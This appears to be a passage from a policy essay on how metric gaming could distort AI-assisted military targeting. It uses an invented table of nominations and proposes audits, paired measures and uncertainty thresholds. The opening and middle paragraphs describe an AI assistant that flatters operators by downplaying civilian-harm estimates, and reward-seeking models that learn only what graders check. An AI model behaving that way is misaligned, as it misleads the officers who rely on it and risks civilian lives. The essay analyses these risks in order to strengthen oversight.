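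The risk for targeting would depend on what developers reward. An assistant trained to produce target nominations that officers approve could raise its score by finding better targets or by leaving out reasons for doubt. IAPS's *AI Decision Support Systems* warns that such a system might tell operators what they want to hear, for example by playing down estimates of civilian harm. If hurried officers approved bad nominations, developers might use those approvals to train the next version. Ambitious officers in Vietnam also learned what headquarters liked, but a software update could spread this behavior to every headquarters at once.

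Developers can estimate whether a model is pursuing the goal or the measure by using a test that can't be run on an officer. They train two copies of the model on documents that give different accounts of what is rewarded, then compare how the copies behave. A military that buys the model may need the developer's help, because the test requires further training. Højmark and colleagues had to revise their documents many times to get reliable results, so a small difference between the copies of a new model might mean only that the test had failed.

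### A tenfold rise in targets

An invented example shows how more nominations can leave a headquarters no better off. Before it gets a new tool, the headquarters nominates 100 targets a day, of which 60% are valid. Its staff can carefully review up to 200 a day. The tool raises nominations to 1,000 a day, but only 30% are valid. In the table, careful review makes no mistakes, while hurried review approves every valid target and 30% of the 700 invalid ones.

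| | Before the tool | Tool with careful review | Tool with hurried review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominations a day | 100 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Nominations reviewed | 100 | 200 | 1,000 |
| Valid targets approved | 60 | 60 | 300 |
| Wrong targets approved | 0 | 0 | 210 |
| Share of reviewed targets approved | 60% | 30% | 51% |

If the staff carefully review 200 nominations chosen at random, they find 60 valid targets, the same number as before, but do twice the work. If the tool ranked its nominations well enough that 80% of its top 200 were valid, they would find 160. The quality of the ranking therefore matters more than the number of nominations.

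When the staff hurry their review, they approve five times as many valid targets as before, but 41% of the targets they approve are wrong. A commander might accept some errors in a desperate battle, but he can't make that choice if he knows only that the staff approved 510 targets. The approval rate is a poor warning because it falls only from 60% to 51% while the valid share of nominations halves.

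An independent audit would reveal the problem. If officers from outside the targeting staff carefully rechecked 50 of the 510 approved targets, chosen at random, they would expect to find about 21 wrong ones. This would take a quarter as much work as a full day of careful review.

The software's own records could also reveal rushed reviews. Ten reviewers working ten hours each would have 30 minutes per target if they reviewed 200 targets, but only six minutes if they reviewed 1,000. A report that gave the average review time alongside the number of approvals would show whether staff had approved more targets by spending less time on each.

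### Which safeguards the evidence supports

A written theory of success would help officials judge whether the 300 valid targets mattered, though it would not help them identify the 210 wrong ones. In Afghanistan, Stephen Downes-Martin proposed that staff write down why each objective mattered before choosing measures. Tollast and colleagues similarly want decisions about targets to follow from a clear strategy with achievable goals.

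Vietnam supports this safeguard but also shows its limits. Without an agreed account of how it would win, the American command could not rank its many measures. But the crossover point was a clear theory of how to win, and it did not stop Westmoreland from pursuing attrition for years. A theory is more useful if it includes a result that would prove it wrong. In Iran, for example, planners could have written that launches should halve within a month of the first strikes and that they would reconsider the campaign if this didn't happen.

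Keeping the measures used for information separate from those used for rewards would reduce the pressure to hurry. DeWees proposes that the people who judge the effects of military actions should be different from those who carry them out, and should have different bosses. He would also average several independent assessments, which reduces random error. If four assessors are each typically wrong by 20 points in unrelated ways, their average is typically wrong by only 10. But if all four are 20 points too optimistic, their average is too.

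Campbell's comparison of Chicago's trusted census with its distrusted vote counts supports this separation, as does the apparent honesty of the hamlet grades in their first year. But staffs in Afghanistan made up figures that nobody seemed to read, which suggests that an unrewarded measure can also become unreliable unless someone cares whether it is accurate.

Developers of AI models can apply the same principle by keeping some tests out of training. Højmark and colleagues warn that training a reward-seeking model to correct its bad behaviour may only teach it what the grader checks. If developers used their test for this training, a good result on it would no longer be reassuring.

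Several people have called for independent audits. In Foreign Policy in Focus, Brian Hudson criticised the lack of a rule requiring a pause, an independent audit and a public account after grave civilian harm. Larry Lewis, the former government adviser, told O'Connor that false assumptions often cause civilian casualties, and that AI that copies existing procedures can make the same errors faster. Gallitelli wants dedicated teams to attack AI systems with false data and look for weaknesses throughout their use. An investigation can explain a disaster after it happens, but regular random checks are better at finding routine errors such as the 210 wrong targets.

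After a new general investigated one Colombian brigade's reported kills, the number fell. This is encouraging evidence for audits, although the general had more power than most auditors. The researchers who tested the hamlet scores had no independent standard to check them against. Targeting auditors would have the same problem if they relied on the database that produced the nominations, and they might also approve the school at Minab as a target.

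Pairing each count with another measure can expose gaming. The Army's 2006 manual in effect recommended this by saying that enemy deaths meant little without an estimate of the enemy's strength. During Operation Speedy Express, the small number of captured weapons raised doubts about the body count. But Colombian soldiers defeated such a check by planting weapons on the civilians they murdered. The second measure should therefore come from a source the unit being judged doesn't control, like the hospital records in Ben Tre.

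Gallitelli proposes pairing a plan's score with an estimate of its uncertainty. In the bridge example, a lead of 30 points would mean little if each score could be wrong by 50. He also wants AI systems to hand a decision to a person when their uncertainty passes a set threshold. The Israeli officers said the army accepted lower ratings when it was short of targets, which suggests that an army could also loosen this threshold when it wants more targets. Someone outside the targeting staff should have to approve any change to the threshold, and the logs should record it.

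None of these writers proposes a date for retiring a count, but a good case exists for setting one, because people and models can learn to game a measure that worked well at first. Ukraine's repeated changes to its points show that officials can revise a scheme quickly. They should set the date in advance, because the coalition in Afghanistan stopped assessing control of districts only after the results had disappointed it. Officials should also use the old and new measures together for a few months. Otherwise, they may mistake a change in the measure for a change in the war, as readers of the hamlet scores could have done in mid-1967. Each major update to an AI model should also trigger a review, because the new version may behave differently.

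Most of these safeguards require more time or staff, which some officials are reluctant to accept. According to one principle in the Digital Targeting Web's slides, legal, ethical and other checks "must accelerate tempo, not constrain it". Tollast and colleagues reply that extra steps can't speed up a process, just as friction can't speed up a moving object. That is true of checks made during each decision, but staff can settle some questions in advance, for example by listing sites that nobody may strike. Random audits after approval take staff time but don't delay strikes.

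Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) examines several of the rules proposed in Congress this year. A House committee's version of the 2027 defence bill would make the Pentagon extend its directive on autonomous weapons to cover mission planning, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. A rule that required only that a person approve each target would still allow the headquarters in the invented example to approve 210 wrong targets a day.
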